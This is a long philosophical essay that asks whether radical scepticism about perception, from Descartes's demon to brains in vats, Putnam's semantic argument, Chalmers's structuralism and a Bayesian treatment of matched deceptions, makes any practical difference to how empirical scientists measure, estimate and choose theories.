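# Does radical doubt about perception matter to empirical science?

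## What radical doubt about perception is, and what it would take for it to matter to science

Radical scepticism is the view that people have no knowledge, or no good reason for belief, about some whole class of things. The class that concerns empirical science is the world outside the mind, including stars, tables, other people and laboratory instruments. Someone can doubt all of that without doubting everything. In *Skepticism*, Echeverri (2025) reserves the term "universal scepticism" for the position that nobody has a reason to believe anything, and counts scepticism about the external world as one of the radical kinds, alongside scepticism about moral values.

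The usual support for the view is a sceptical hypothesis, a story in which a person's experience is just as it is now but most of their beliefs about the world are false. An early example comes from the Daoist philosopher Zhuangzi, who in the fourth century BCE dreamed that he was a butterfly and on waking wondered whether he was really a butterfly dreaming that it was Zhuangzi (Massey, *Skepticism*).

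Empirical science depends on perception at every stage. Somebody reads a dial or looks at a screen, and if that reading is worthless, so is any conclusion drawn from it. Hardly any physicists or biologists think about radical scepticism, though it seems to threaten all their work. Whether they are right to ignore it is a question about scientific practice as much as about knowledge.

### Descartes's three steps

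In *Meditations* (1641), Descartes gave radical doubt about perception the form that most later philosophers have worked from. He wanted to build something lasting in the sciences, so he resolved to withhold his assent from anything he could find a reason to doubt. Newman (1994), in *Descartes on Unknown Faculties and Our Knowledge of the External World*, points out that Descartes gives his reasons for doubt in order of increasing strength.

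Descartes starts with ordinary error. The senses sometimes mislead us about things that are tiny or far away, and he thinks it prudent never to trust fully anyone who has deceived us even once. Alone, this argument casts doubt on very little. Someone can misjudge the shape of a distant tower and still have no reason to doubt that he is, to use Descartes's own examples, sitting by a fire in a winter gown with a sheet of paper in his hands. Descartes briefly considers madmen who believe that they are kings or have bodies of glass, but drops the comparison because anyone who followed their example would seem just as mad.

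The dream argument goes further. Descartes has often believed in his sleep that he was sitting by that same fire in that same gown, when he was lying undressed in bed, and he can find no conclusive mark that separates waking from sleep. So he supposes that he is dreaming now, that his eyes are not open and his hand is not reaching out, and that perhaps he has no hands at all and no body like the one he sees. But painters who invent a satyr combine the parts of real animals, and even a painter who thought up something wholly new would have to use real colours. Descartes reasons that dreams also need real ingredients, including bodily nature in general, shape, quantity, place and time. He concludes that arithmetic and geometry remain certain, because two and three make five whether he is awake or asleep, but that physics, astronomy and medicine are doubtful, because they deal with composite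 things. He reaches this doubt about the empirical sciences surprisingly early, from the dream argument, before he introduces the demon.

Descartes next considers an all-powerful God, who could have arranged for there to be no earth, sky, shape or place, yet for all of it to appear exactly as it does now. Such a God could even make Descartes go wrong every time he adds two and three. Descartes considers the objection that a good God would not do this, and replies that if goodness ruled out constant deception, it should also rule out occasional deception, which plainly happens. Some readers would rather deny that God exists. Descartes replies that if chance or fate produced him, then the weaker the cause, the more likely he is to be so imperfect that he always errs.

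Descartes introduces the demon last, more as a discipline than as a further argument. He notices that his old opinions keep returning, and admits that they are highly probable and more rational to believe than to deny. To counter this habit of belief, he pretends that a powerful and cunning spirit is doing all it can to deceive him, that the sky, the earth, colours and sounds are no better than dreams, and that he has no eyes, flesh or senses.

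Very few beliefs survive this doubt. Descartes concludes in the Second Meditation that he must exist, since no deceiver can make him nothing while he thinks he is something, and that he certainly *seems* to see a light, hear a noise and feel heat. An experimenter in his position would have to give up "the thermometer reads 78 degrees" but could keep "I seem to see a thermometer reading 78 degrees".

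### The brain in a vat

Philosophers today mostly imagine a brain in a vat, attached to a computer, rather than a dream or a demon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* suggests why. Some critics of the dream argument object that dreams are less vivid and less coherent than waking life. A demon avoids that objection, but its powers are unexplained. The brain scenario requires only much more advanced neuroscience. Šuster (2018), in *"The Brain in Vat" at the Intersection*, traces the idea to the Canadian neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, who operated on waking epilepsy patients from the 1930s and found that electrically stimulating the right spot on the cortex could trigger quite complex memories.

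Harman (1973), in *Thought*, may have been the first to put the brain-in-a-vat scenario to philosophical use. He imagined a playful brain surgeon who gives you normal experiences by stimulating your cortex while you lie on a table in his laboratory, with wires running from your head to a large computer. You may always have lain there, or you may have had an accident after which the surgeon could save only your brain. Hilary Putnam made the scenario famous in 1981 and extended it so that every sentient creature is, and always has been, a brain in a vat. He argued that this could not be true of us because of how words refer to things. Šuster stresses that Putnam's version needs no villain, since the universe might just happen to consist of machinery that tends brains.

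These versions differ in how much of the world they keep, which matters when the beliefs in question are scientific. Harman's story still has a laboratory, a surgeon and a computer. A chemist on that operating table who believes that ethanol boils at about 78 °C may well be right about ethanol, but she is wrong that there is a flask of it in front of her. Putnam's universe keeps the brains and the other minds, but has no chemists with hands. *Putnam's Proof Revisited*, by Thorpe and Wright, gives the barest version, in which you always have been and always will be a brain in a vat. That world has never contained ethanol, or anything else except the brain, its vat and a supercomputer that always keeps your experiences coherent with your false assumptions about what you are and where you live.

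A sceptical hypothesis can rule out knowledge without making every belief false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets two minimum conditions on such a hypothesis: if it were true, you could still hold the belief in question, but the belief would not be knowledge. Someone who dreams that it is raining while it happens to be raining outside has a true belief but does not know that it is raining. The chemist on Harman's table may be in much the same position about ethanol. The sceptic then argues that anyone who cannot rule out the hypothesis already lacks the knowledge, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

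How hard such a story is to check depends on how carefully its author builds it. A matched deception is a sceptical hypothesis built to predict exactly the experiences that the ordinary view of the world predicts. Thorpe and Wright's vat is one, because if you were in it, you would have the same experiences you have now. So is the long, perfectly coherent dream that Massey describes, in which puppies grow up at the proper rate. You can't rule out this dream by pointing out that you have felt pain and that pain wakes sleepers, because you learned that fact about sleepers from experience, which may be part of the dream.

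A matched deception yields no predictions of its own. Its defender must rely on ordinary science to predict what a thermometer will show tomorrow. Many other sceptical scenarios do yield predictions. An ordinary dream ends, and the dreamer discovers that it was a dream. A vat whose computer ran short of memory might produce gaps or repetitions that an envatted physicist could look for.

### Doubts that a check can settle

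G. E. Moore, the British philosopher of common sense, held up his hand and claimed to know that it was there. Massey imagines someone objecting that the room is dim and Moore may be holding up a small statue. Moore would owe the objector an answer, and he could give one by turning up the light or letting the objector touch the hand. He could not answer in this way if the objector suggested that Moore was dreaming the hand, the light and the objector, because the sceptic has designed that suggestion to rule out any answer of this kind.

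The same contrast appears in a laboratory. Suppose a chemist measures the boiling point of ethanol at standard pressure and gets 81.0 °C, where the published tables give 78.4. She suspects the thermometer. She puts it in melting ice, where it should read 0, and it reads 2.6. In boiling water, it reads 102.6 instead of 100. The thermometer reads 2.6 degrees too high both times, so she subtracts the error from her measurement and keeps the corrected result. Her doubt was local, meaning a doubt about a particular observer, sense, instrument or result that other observations can settle. She could settle it because she still trusted other things, including the ice, the pressure gauge and her own eyesight.

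If the same chemist were in a vat and the deception were a matched one, she could still repeat the ice bath, borrow a second thermometer and ask a colleague to read it. But the ice, the second thermometer and the colleague's voice would all come from the same computer, and each would be what she would expect in an ordinary laboratory. Doubt about whether she is in that position is global doubt, which covers all perception at once and leaves nothing to check it against.

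A doubt is global when nothing lies outside it. The size and strangeness of the suspected error have little to do with this. A chemist who fears that solvent fumes have made her hallucinate may distrust everything she saw and heard that afternoon, but her doubt is still local, because a colleague who was out of the building can look at the flask and the notebook, and so can she the next morning.

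### What would count as a difference

The faulty thermometer also shows how a doubt can bear on science. It can change the best design of an experiment. The chemist now has a reason to test her thermometer in an ice bath before every run. A doubt can also change how much confidence a result deserves, even when nobody can run the experiment again. If the thermometer had broken before she could test it, she would have had to report the old figure with a wider margin of error, or lower her credence in it (her degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1). Finally, a doubt can change which theories are acceptable. A student who had built a theory of impure ethanol on those extra 2.6 degrees would have to abandon it. A theory can also be the source of the doubt, if its truth would mean that nobody could trust the observations in its favour.

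Global doubt matters to science if a competent scientist who took it seriously would do or conclude anything different. Two chemists might have the same training, data and local doubts, so both check their thermometers. One of them also gives some real credence to the possibility that she is a brain in a vat, without believing it. If radical doubt matters to science, she should somewhere make a measurement her colleague skips, draw a wider error bar, or reject a theory her colleague accepts. If she reports the same boiling point with the same margin of error and only declines to say that she *knows* it, the doubt has changed her views about knowledge but not her chemistry.

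The two chemists must share the same local doubts, because scientists have many good reasons to distrust their eyes and their equipment. If a misprinted scale would justify a precaution anyway, that precaution is no evidence that the demon is relevant. The case is still awkward if the doubting chemist lowers her credence in every result she has ever accepted by the same tiny amount. Her credences would then differ from her colleague's, though perhaps none of her decisions would.

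Those who think radical doubt makes no difference to working scientists can grant that nobody has refuted the sceptic. They argue that a deception designed to match the ordinary view predicts the same readings, and so gives no reason to prefer one experimental design or theory to another. Even a chemist who is a brain in a vat does better to test her thermometer if she wants to anticipate what she will experience next. Echeverri remarks that the sciences have the most stringent standards of evidence, and that nobody expects scientists to produce reasons against radical sceptical hypotheses. Proponents of this view can also quote Descartes, who explains that he takes his distrust so far because he is concerned for the moment with knowledge and not with action.

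Their opponents appeal to history and to physics. Echeverri notes that the new physical science of early modern Europe grew up amid uncertainty about the powers of the human mind, and that many philosophers of the time saw scepticism as a phase thought had to go through before anyone could lay firm foundations for science. On this view, some of the caution in present-day experiments began as a response to a very general doubt about human faculties, and the sharp distinction between that doubt and the chemist's worry about her thermometer was drawn only later. The argument from physics is that some theories of the universe seem to imply that most observers with experiences like ours are badly mistaken about their surroundings. A physicist inclined to accept such a theory cannot dismiss the mistake as a merely philosophical puzzle. Descartes argues similarly in his reply to the unbelievers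 that how far he should trust his faculties depends on what produced them.

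## How the sceptical argument works, and what its critics deny

A story about a brain in a vat does not show by itself that anyone lacks knowledge. The sceptic has to add a principle, either about knowledge or about evidence. The better-known argument uses a principle about knowledge, and "I" in it stands for whoever is thinking it through:

1. If I know that I have hands, I can know that I am not a handless brain in a vat.
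2. I cannot know that I am not a handless brain in a vat.
3. Therefore, I do not know that I have hands.

This argument relies on closure, the principle that if you know one thing and another follows from it, you can know the other thing too. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on scepticism explains why closure needs a small restriction. Every logical truth follows from anything you know, including logical truths too long for anyone to read, so the principle can hold only for consequences that are obvious to the person concerned. The sceptic can accept this restriction, because it is obvious that someone with hands is not handless. Dreams are harder for the sceptic to use, because a dreamer's beliefs can happen to be true. Having hands does not entail being awake, so the sceptic can't use closure alone to argue that someone who knows they have hands can also know they are awake.

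The other argument concerns underdetermination, the situation in which the evidence fits rival hypotheses equally well:

1. If my evidence favours neither of two incompatible hypotheses, I have no good reason to believe either.
2. My evidence does not favour my having hands over my being a handless brain in a vat.
3. Therefore, I have no good reason to believe that I have hands.

The sceptic supports the claim about evidence by arguing that a brain in a vat could have exactly my experiences, and that experiences are all the evidence I have. This argument is supposed to apply even to people whose beliefs are all true. According to *Perspectival Externalism Is the Antidote for Radical Skepticism*, the sceptic reasons that experiences a brain in a vat could share are too loosely connected to the world to reveal it to anyone.

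Timothy Williamson rejects this account of evidence. He holds that a person's evidence consists of what she knows. A chemist looking at a real flask knows that there is a flask in front of her, and a brain in a vat does not know this, so their evidence differs even though everything looks the same to both. It follows that the chemist can tell she is not in a vat, even though a brain in a vat cannot tell that it is in one. A defender of the sceptical argument might accept the logic but reply that it gives little help to a chemist who is wondering which of the two she is. Other philosophers grant that the experiences fit both hypotheses and argue that an ordinary world explains them better.

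### Losing knowledge and losing reasons

Weak scepticism denies only that we have knowledge, while strong scepticism denies that we have any good reason for our beliefs. If the weak sceptic is right, a chemist must stop saying she *knows* that ethanol boils at about 78.4 °C, but she can still say that her measurements support 78.4 °C far better than 60 °C. Most scientists could accept this because they are fallibilists, meaning they think even their best-supported results may be wrong, and they publish estimates with margins of error.

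If the strong sceptic is right, the measurements give the fallibilist no more reason to believe 78.4 than 60, and the ice bath gave her no reason to correct her thermometer. She can't dismiss this, because her whole method is to prefer the better-supported hypothesis, and the strong sceptic denies that any hypothesis about the world has better support than its rivals.

The closure argument can also lead to strong scepticism if the sceptic replaces "know" with "have good reason to believe" throughout. The sceptic doesn't need to raise the standards for a good reason, because whatever obviously follows from a claim should have at least as much support as the claim itself. So someone with no reason at all to think she is not in a vat has no reason at all to believe she has hands. But the sceptic now needs the much bolder premise that nobody has even a slight reason to think they are not in a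 vat.

The Stanford entry suggests a shorter argument from the weak form to the strong. If you know that you do not know something, the argument goes, then plausibly you are not justified in believing it either. A fallibilist should resist this. Someone with one ticket in a fair million-ticket lottery knows that she does not know it will lose, yet she has excellent reason to be almost certain that it will. Perhaps she should not believe outright that it will lose, but her high credence is fully justified, and most scientific work requires only high credence.

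### Moore's hands

In *Proof of an External World*, Moore (1939) set out to prove that there are things outside our minds. He held up one hand and then the other, said that here was one hand and here was another, and concluded that two human hands existed. He gave three conditions for a proof: the premise must differ from the conclusion, he must know the premise, and the conclusion must follow. He insisted that his proof met all three. He compared it to proving to a doubter that a page contains three misprints by pointing to them one by one.

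Moore admitted that he could not prove he was holding up a hand, since he would first have to prove he was not dreaming. He said that he had conclusive evidence of being awake but could not list it all, and that people can know things they cannot prove.

But Moore's evidence that he has a hand may not be evidence for what follows from it. In an example from James Pryor, you know that Jim has a pet, and then you learn that it is hairless. It is now more likely that Jim has a hairless dog, but less likely that he has a dog, even though every hairless dog is a dog. In the same way, the look and feel of a hand may support "here is a hand" without supporting "I am not a handless brain in a vat". Many philosophers suspect that Moore needed some reason to reject the possibility that he was a brain in a vat before he could trust the look of his hand.

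A chemist who sides with Moore can still claim to know whatever she ordinarily claims to know, and she can settle laboratory disputes the way he settled the one about misprints. But against strong scepticism, she has only his assurance that the evidence exists.

### Zebras and painted mules

Fred Dretske rejected closure in 1970 with an example set in a zoo. A visitor sees some striped animals and knows that they are zebras. If they are zebras, they are not mules that the zoo authorities have disguised as zebras. But her evidence is how the animals look, and disguised mules would look the same. Dretske concluded that she knows they are zebras but does not know that they are not disguised mules, even though this plainly follows.

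Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, published in 1981, has the same result. On this theory, you know something only if it is true, you believe it, and the method you used would lead you to believe it if it were true but not if it were false. A chemist can know that her flask is at 78 °C because, if it had been at 70 °C, the thermometer would have shown 70 and she would have believed that instead. But if she were a brain in a vat, she would still believe that she was not one, so she does not know that she is not in a vat, even though she knows the temperature.

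Jonathan Vogel offers a counterexample to Nozick's theory of knowledge. You leave a glass of ice-cold lemonade in the hot sun, talk on the telephone indoors for half an hour, and conclude that the drink is no longer ice-cold. Surely you know this. Yet if the lemonade had somehow stayed cold, you would still believe that it had warmed up, so on Nozick's theory you do not know that it is no longer ice-cold. This looks like a serious problem for scientists too, because they often draw conclusions about things they are not currently observing.

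Dretske's example has its own weakness. Closure requires the visitor to have some reason to think that the animals are not disguised mules, but that reason need not come from their stripes. She might rely on what she knows about zoos. Laboratories routinely use separate evidence in this way. A reading of 78 cannot show that a thermometer isn't stuck at 78, but an earlier test in an ice bath can. The chemist may then know both the temperature and that the thermometer works, on different evidence. Nobody has a comparable test for whether we are brains in vats, so defending closure brings back the sceptic's challenge.

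Induction also provides an argument against closure. Suppose a chemist boils a hundred samples of ethanol at 78.4 °C and concludes that all pure ethanol boils at that temperature under the same conditions. Her conclusion rules out the possibility that her samples boil at 78.4 °C but some other pure ethanol does not under those conditions. By closure, she has reason to reject that possibility. Her results can hardly be the reason, because the possibility already includes them. Either she had a reason before testing any samples, or closure fails. The Stanford entry does not treat this argument as decisive, since some philosophers think evidence can count against a hypothesis that entails it, and others accept that induction needs reasons in advance.

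If Dretske and Nozick are right, scientists can claim to know many of their results without claiming to know that they are not in vats. But they would have to be more careful about claiming to know what they deduce from those results, which is a serious drawback in physics. They would still face the underdetermination argument, which does not rely on closure.

### Reliable processes

Reliabilists such as Alvin Goldman hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can show that the process is reliable. A thermometer can give accurate readings even if nobody has tested it, and on this view eyesight can likewise justify beliefs without being shown to be reliable. If the chemist's eyes work well, she is justified in believing what she sees, even though a brain in a vat with matching experiences would not be. Unlike Nozick's theory, reliabilism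 offers an answer to strong scepticism as well as weak.

Ernest Sosa defends a related condition, safety. A belief is safe if it would not easily have been false. If the world is roughly as we take it to be, nobody could easily have been a brain in a vat, so your belief that you are not one is safe. The belief fails Nozick's test because you would still hold it if you were in a vat, but Sosa thinks philosophers have confused that test with safety.

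Reliabilism seems to make it too easy to justify trusting an instrument. Vogel imagined a driver who has never checked whether her petrol gauge works. She looks at it and forms two beliefs, that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, and infers that the gauge was right this time. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is accurate. If the gauge is reliable, she formed each of these beliefs reliably, but she has never tested the gauge. Any laboratory would reject such a calibration. Yet if all perception is in question, every check we could run would have the same problem, because it would rely on the perception it was meant to test.

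According to the reliabilist, if a scientist's senses and instruments are reliable, she has good reasons and probably knowledge. Their reliability may be all she needs in order to know, but the reliabilist's account does not show her that they are reliable.

### Contextualism

According to contextualists, "know" and "justified" work rather like "tall". One can say without contradiction that a fifth-grader is tall for his class but not tall for a professional basketball player. Similarly, a chemist can truly say at work that she knows what is in a flask, and truly say in a seminar on Descartes that she does not, because the standard for knowledge is higher in the seminar.

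This explains why the sceptical argument seems sound in a philosophy seminar but has so little effect on people once they leave. It's also an attractive answer to weak scepticism. A scientist can write "we know that ethanol boils at about 78.4 °C" in a journal and be right, even if a philosopher in a seminar can truly deny that the scientist knows it.

But the strong sceptic denies that we have *any* justification for rejecting the vat, so lowering the standard does not answer him. The Stanford entry points out that contextualists assume we meet the lower standard, and need an independent argument that we do. The same objection applies to a related view, on which the justification required depends on what is at stake. A faint memory of juice in the fridge might be enough for someone who fancies a drink but not for a diabetic who urgently needs sugar. Laboratories make a similar distinction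 when they demand more tests of a drug than of a paint. But this view still requires that the faint memory provide some justification.

### Wittgenstein's hinges

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote the notes that became *On Certainty* largely in response to Moore. He thought that Moore was wrong to say he *knew* he had hands, and that the sceptic was wrong to doubt it. He argued that some things have to stay fixed if we are to investigate anything else, just as hinges have to stay put if a door is to turn. One of his examples is someone running an experiment, who may doubt many things but not that the apparatus in front of him exists.

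The chemist with the faulty thermometer treated the ice and her own eyesight as hinges, which she took for granted when she doubted the thermometer. If she had doubted those as well, it is hard to say what her doubt about the thermometer would have amounted to. Charles Peirce and later pragmatists also insisted that doubt needs a reason, though they argued for this differently from Wittgenstein.

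Needing to assume something does not make it true. In On Certainty, Wittgenstein counts it as certain that nobody has ever been to the moon, because he thought the whole of physics forbade us to believe otherwise. The book appeared in 1969, the year of the first moon landing. He did allow that such certainties can shift over time, and the existence of physical objects is a much more basic assumption than the limits of rocketry. Still, the sceptic can agree that science needs certainties like these and ask why that is a reason to believe them.

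In response, Crispin Wright argues that we have an *entitlement* to accept that we are not in a sceptical scenario, even without any evidence for it, because otherwise we could not be justified in believing anything. By acceptance he means roughly acting and reasoning as one would if one believed it. On this view, a scientist may rely on her eyes and defend her results with evidence in the usual way, but she would have to concede that this evidence ultimately rests on something she has no evidence for. A defender of Wright might doubt that this would trouble many chemists, but that doubt is not an argument, and a strong sceptic will reply that permission to act as if something were true is no reason to think it is.

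### Putnam on what a brain in a vat can say

Hilary Putnam's reply turns on what words mean. Versions of his argument run roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can refer to a kind of thing without some causal contact with it, or with things in terms of which they can describe it.
2. A brain that has always been in a vat has had no such contact with brains or vats.
3. So its words "brain" and "vat" do not refer to brains and vats.
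4. My words "brain" and "vat" do refer to brains and vats.
5. Therefore, I am not a brain that has always been in a vat.

To support the claim about causal contact, Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that its lakes hold a different liquid, which looks and behaves like water at normal temperatures. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the liquids apart by their chemistry. Putnam thought the two populations were still talking about different things when they said "water", because each had grown up around a different liquid.

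A lifelong brain in a vat has only ever had experiences produced by a computer. Its word "brain", if it refers to anything, might refer to the brains in its simulated images or to the parts of the program that produce them. When it says "I am a brain in a vat", it would then be saying that it is a brain in a vat within the images. That is false, because it has an ordinary body in the images, so the sentence cannot be true when the brain says it.

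Critics of step 4 object that I can't know that my word "brain" refers to brains unless I already know that I am not in a vat. Putnam's defenders reply that whatever language I speak, I can truly say in it that "brain" refers to brains. Thomas Nagel raised a different worry, that if Putnam is right, I should express my scepticism by saying that perhaps I cannot even think the truth about what I am.

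The argument also fails for anyone who has entered the vat recently. Suppose surgeons moved the chemist's brain into one last night. She learned the words "brain" and "vat" among real brains and vats, and their meanings would not change overnight. She would therefore be right to say this morning that she is a brain in a vat, and wrong to say that she has hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on content externalism reports that some of Putnam's defenders rule out this possibility by appealing to the present state of medical technology. That is a sensible reason by ordinary standards, but it has nothing to do with the meanings of words, and the sceptic will ask how we know what medical technology can do.

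If Putnam's argument works, an experimenter can say that she has not spent her whole life in a vat. The argument doesn't rule out that she was put in one recently, which is a large gap for her, since none of today's readings would then come from a real flask.

### Chalmers on true beliefs in a simulation

Putnam tried to show that we are not brains in vats. David Chalmers, in *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*, argues that we could be and still be right about most things. He thinks Putnam's argument leaves too many sceptical hypotheses unrefuted, because the meaning of some words, such as "computer", does not depend on the speaker's surroundings in the way that the meaning of "water" does. Someone in a computer simulation can therefore coherently wonder whether she is in one. Chalmers denies that she would have to give up her belief in tables if she were.

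His argument starts from what physical words mean. Mass, he says, is roughly whatever makes things hard to accelerate, makes them subject to gravity and normally causes experiences of heaviness. On this view, "there is a two-kilogram object three metres from me" describes a structure: something exists with properties that play the mass role and the distance role, related to each other and to my experience in certain ways. Chalmers then reasons:

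1. All physical claims are equivalent to claims about structure.
2. A simulation that models the ordinary world completely has the structure that makes the positive claims true.
3. So any positive physical claim that would be true in the ordinary world is true in the simulation.

Chalmers restricts this to positive claims because a simulation contains extra things, such as the computer that runs it. In a simulation, the two-kilogram object would be a data structure and its mass a property of the data, but the object would still exist. Chalmers answers the objection that data cannot have mass by arguing that if we discovered that mass is not a fundamental property, or that a god keeps every law of nature in force, we would not conclude that nothing has mass.

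Some scientific beliefs would be false in some simulations. Laws that seem unbreakable may have exceptions if someone can reprogram the machine. If the simulation models only the solar system in detail, astronomers may be wrong about distant galaxies. If it models only large objects in detail, a chemist may be wrong that ethanol consists of molecules, though right that it boils at 78.4 °C. People who had recently entered a simulation would have many false beliefs about their immediate surroundings, but would keep many true beliefs from before. Chalmers also accepts that our physical beliefs would be false if our experiences were orderly by coincidence, with nothing producing them, but he rejects that hypothesis because it explains nothing.

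Avnur (2023), in *Veridicalism and Scepticism*, grants all this but says it leaves us just as ignorant as before. Instead of saying we don't know whether there is a table here, because we might be in a vat, Chalmers would have us say we don't know whether this table is a vat-table. A sceptic could invent the word "tabby" for whatever causes her table experiences and behaves as tables do, and she would then know as much about tabbies as Chalmers claims to know about tables. Avnur adds that if we cannot rule out the vat, we can never learn what tables ultimately are, because the machine could plant misleading evidence.

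That is a good objection to Chalmers's argument as a cure for philosophical anxiety, but it's less clear that it matters to a chemist. Much of her work concerns how things behave, so a sceptic who admits that tabbies exist and behave like tables has conceded much of what she studies. Avnur, however, questions whether the study of hidden causes, such as those behind photosynthesis, would be safe from a demon bent on misleading us. Chalmers's argument helps only where the simulation contains the structure that the scientist describes.

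Other minds are a harder case, and Chalmers says he has not dealt with them. Helton (2023), in *On being a lonely brain-in-a-vat*, imagines a vat whose makers died out long ago. The brain in it seems to share a planet with nearly eight billion people, but each of them runs on what is in effect an enormous look-up table that lists a suitable response to every situation. Helton agrees with the philosopher Ned Block that such a program would have no thoughts, and argues that it would have no feelings either.

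Helton says that if we discovered that trains ran on look-up tables, it would be unclear whether to stop calling them trains. If we discovered the same about our friends, we would be shocked and conclude that they had never felt joy. A mind needs more than the right outward structure, though that may be enough for a train. Even functionalists can agree, because they define mental states by their relations to one another as well as to outward behaviour.

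Helton shows that many other ordinary beliefs would be false in such a world. Nobody there would be building a sandcastle, since building requires an intention; their hands would only move the sand. Claims about what artists wanted or what revolutionaries aimed at would also be false. Some sciences would be affected more than others. A chemist could still use a colleague's readings, provided the look-up table reliably produced the right ones. But in a trial of a new painkiller, the patients would fill in their questionnaires and their pain scores might fall as expected, and Chalmers's argument would entitle the researchers to believe that the scores had fallen, but not that anyone had been in pain.

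## Why no observation can count against a perfectly matched deception

Suppose a chemist wants to know whether a new catalyst speeds up a slow reaction. According to theory T1 it does, and according to theory T2 it makes no difference. She starts with no preference between them. She adds the catalyst, and the reaction finishes within an hour. The chance of this was 0.8 if T1 is true and 0.2 if T2 is true. Statisticians call these figures likelihoods, where the likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed evidence if that hypothesis is true.

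Bayes's rule is the standard rule for revising credences in light of evidence. To apply it, the chemist multiplies her old odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods. Her old odds were 1 to 1 and the ratio is 4, so her new odds are 4 to 1 in favour of T1, a credence of 0.8.

She can ask in the same way whether she is in a vat. Let O be the ordinary view of the world, S a sceptical hypothesis and E her evidence. P(S) is her credence in S before the evidence arrives, known as her prior, and P(S|E) is her credence afterwards. By Bayes's rule, P(S|E) = P(S) × P(E|S) / P(E), and the same holds with O in place of S. Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(E) and leaves the rule in its odds form:

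P(S|E) / P(O|E) = P(S) / P(O) × P(E|S) / P(E|O)

A perfectly matched deception (S) makes every possible observation exactly as likely as the ordinary view (O) does. The ratio of these likelihoods is always 1, so no number of observations can change the odds of S to O. A lifetime without glitches is therefore no evidence against S. A bizarre experience couldn't support S either, because it is exactly as improbable on S as on O. The sceptic in Rinard's *Pragmatic Skepticism* (2018) bases the underdetermination argument on this equality.

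S also has versions that correspond to the theories scientists actually test. In S1, the computer simulates a catalyst that behaves as T1 describes, and in S2, it simulates one that behaves as T2 describes. Suppose S1 and S2 divide the prior of S in the same proportions as T1 and T2 divide the prior of O, and each gives the evidence the same likelihood as its counterpart does. The evidence then favours S1 over S2 exactly as strongly as it favours T1 over T2, so the chemist can work out how the catalyst is likely to behave without first deciding whether she is in a vat.

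### One experiment

Suppose the chemist has a credence of 0.01 in S, which is roughly what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *1% Skepticism*, assigns to all radical sceptical scenarios together. There are four possibilities:

| Possibility | Credence before | Likelihood of the result | Product | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world, catalyst works (T1) | 0.495 | 0.8 | 0.396 | 0.792 |
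| Ordinary world, catalyst useless (T2) | 0.495 | 0.2 | 0.099 | 0.198 |
| Deception, catalyst works (S1) | 0.005 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Deception, catalyst useless (S2) | 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The products add up to 0.5, and dividing each by 0.5 gives the last column. Her credence in S is still 0.01. Her credence that the catalyst works is 0.8 whether she assumes O (0.792 out of 0.99) or S (0.008 out of 0.01). A colleague who gives S no credence will make the same forecast about the next batch.

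The two chemists may still disagree slightly. If Chalmers is right, a catalyst in a complete simulation really speeds up a reaction, and both chemists have a credence of 0.8 in T1 itself. If he is wrong, the doubting chemist's credence that a real catalyst is acting on real chemicals is only 0.792, and she would have to lower her credence in everything else she believes about the laboratory by the same proportion, one per cent.

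The result does count against S if S is instead an unmatched deception, such as a badly run vat in which experiments usually produce nonsense. Say the likelihood of this normal result under S is only 0.05. Under O, the ordinary view, it is 0.5, the average of 0.8 and 0.2. The result is a tenth as likely under S as under O, so the odds of S to O fall from 1:99 to 1:990, and her credence in S falls from 0.01 to about 0.001. A sceptical hypothesis that makes its own predictions can be tested like any other, and people have tried such tests even on solipsism, the view that nothing exists except one's own stream of conscious experience.

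### What these results assume

Both results require the evidence to be described in a way that is neutral between S and O, such as "I seem to see that the reaction has finished". Williamson would not accept this restriction. On his view, a chemist in a real laboratory also has the evidence that the reaction *has* finished, and this evidence has a likelihood of zero on a hypothesis in which there is no reaction.

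Her credence in S stays at exactly 0.01 only because S and O are the only hypotheses in the example. Suppose she had started with 0.01 in S, 0.89 in O and 0.1 in the hypothesis that she was having an ordinary dream, and then ruled out the dream. Her credence in S would rise to about 0.011, and her credence in O would rise in the same proportion, so the odds between them would not change.

The most important assumption is that S mirrors the ordinary theories and their priors. Nothing about vats in general requires this, and both results can fail without it. Suppose the chemist suspects that anyone who simulates a laboratory would prefer dull chemistry, so she gives the useless catalyst nine-tenths of the prior of S. The likelihood of S is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.26, against 0.5 for O. The fast reaction now counts against S, whose probability falls to about 0.005. Within S, the catalyst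 is still more likely to be useless than to work, by roughly 0.69 to 0.31.

The effect on her chemistry is slight because she gave S so little credence. Her overall credence that the catalyst will go on working is 0.797 instead of 0.8. If she had divided her credence equally between S and O, the figure would be 0.63, and she would have a good reason to collect more data than her colleague. But she would need a reason for her opinion about the simulators' tastes, and it is hard to see where she could get one. The sceptic can't supply it without making S testable. He stipulated a perfect match so that no observation could count against S, but given that match, S can't affect her forecasts either.

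Huemer (2016), in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, gives a reason to doubt that a deception would match for long. If laws of nature produce our experiences, we can expect tables to keep behaving like tables. If a deceiver produces them, the deceiver could change any regularity at any moment. Someone who accepts this should think the pattern more likely to break tomorrow if there is a deceiver than if the ordinary view is true. Past data cannot count against a version of the deception that matches them perfectly and diverges only at midnight, but observations after midnight can. Accepting Huemer's reasoning would also make a chemist slightly less confident about tomorrow's experiments, so this sceptical hypothesis does affect science. The ordinary view also has versions in which the laws change at midnight, and scientists already face the old problem of why they should ignore those.

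### Whether the ordinary world explains experience better

If no evidence can change the odds of S to O, those odds depend entirely on the chemist's starting credences. A sceptic will ask why the chemist gave S a credence of 0.01 and not 0.5.

She might answer that we should reject a hypothesis of massive deception simply because it posits massive deception. Vogel (1993), in *Dismissing Skeptical Possibilities*, describes a case where such a rule fails. Duke has swallowed a pill from one of two bottles, one of aspirin and one of LSD, and can't remember which. He then seems to see a rabbit. If he may dismiss the idea that his senses are deceiving him, he can conclude that there is a rabbit, that he is not hallucinating, and therefore that he took the aspirin, even though he has no evidence that he did. Restricting the rule to total deception avoids this example, but the rule then looks like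 a special exemption. We normally reject hypotheses because they are needlessly complicated or the data do not support them, and Vogel wants a reason of that general kind for rejecting the demon.

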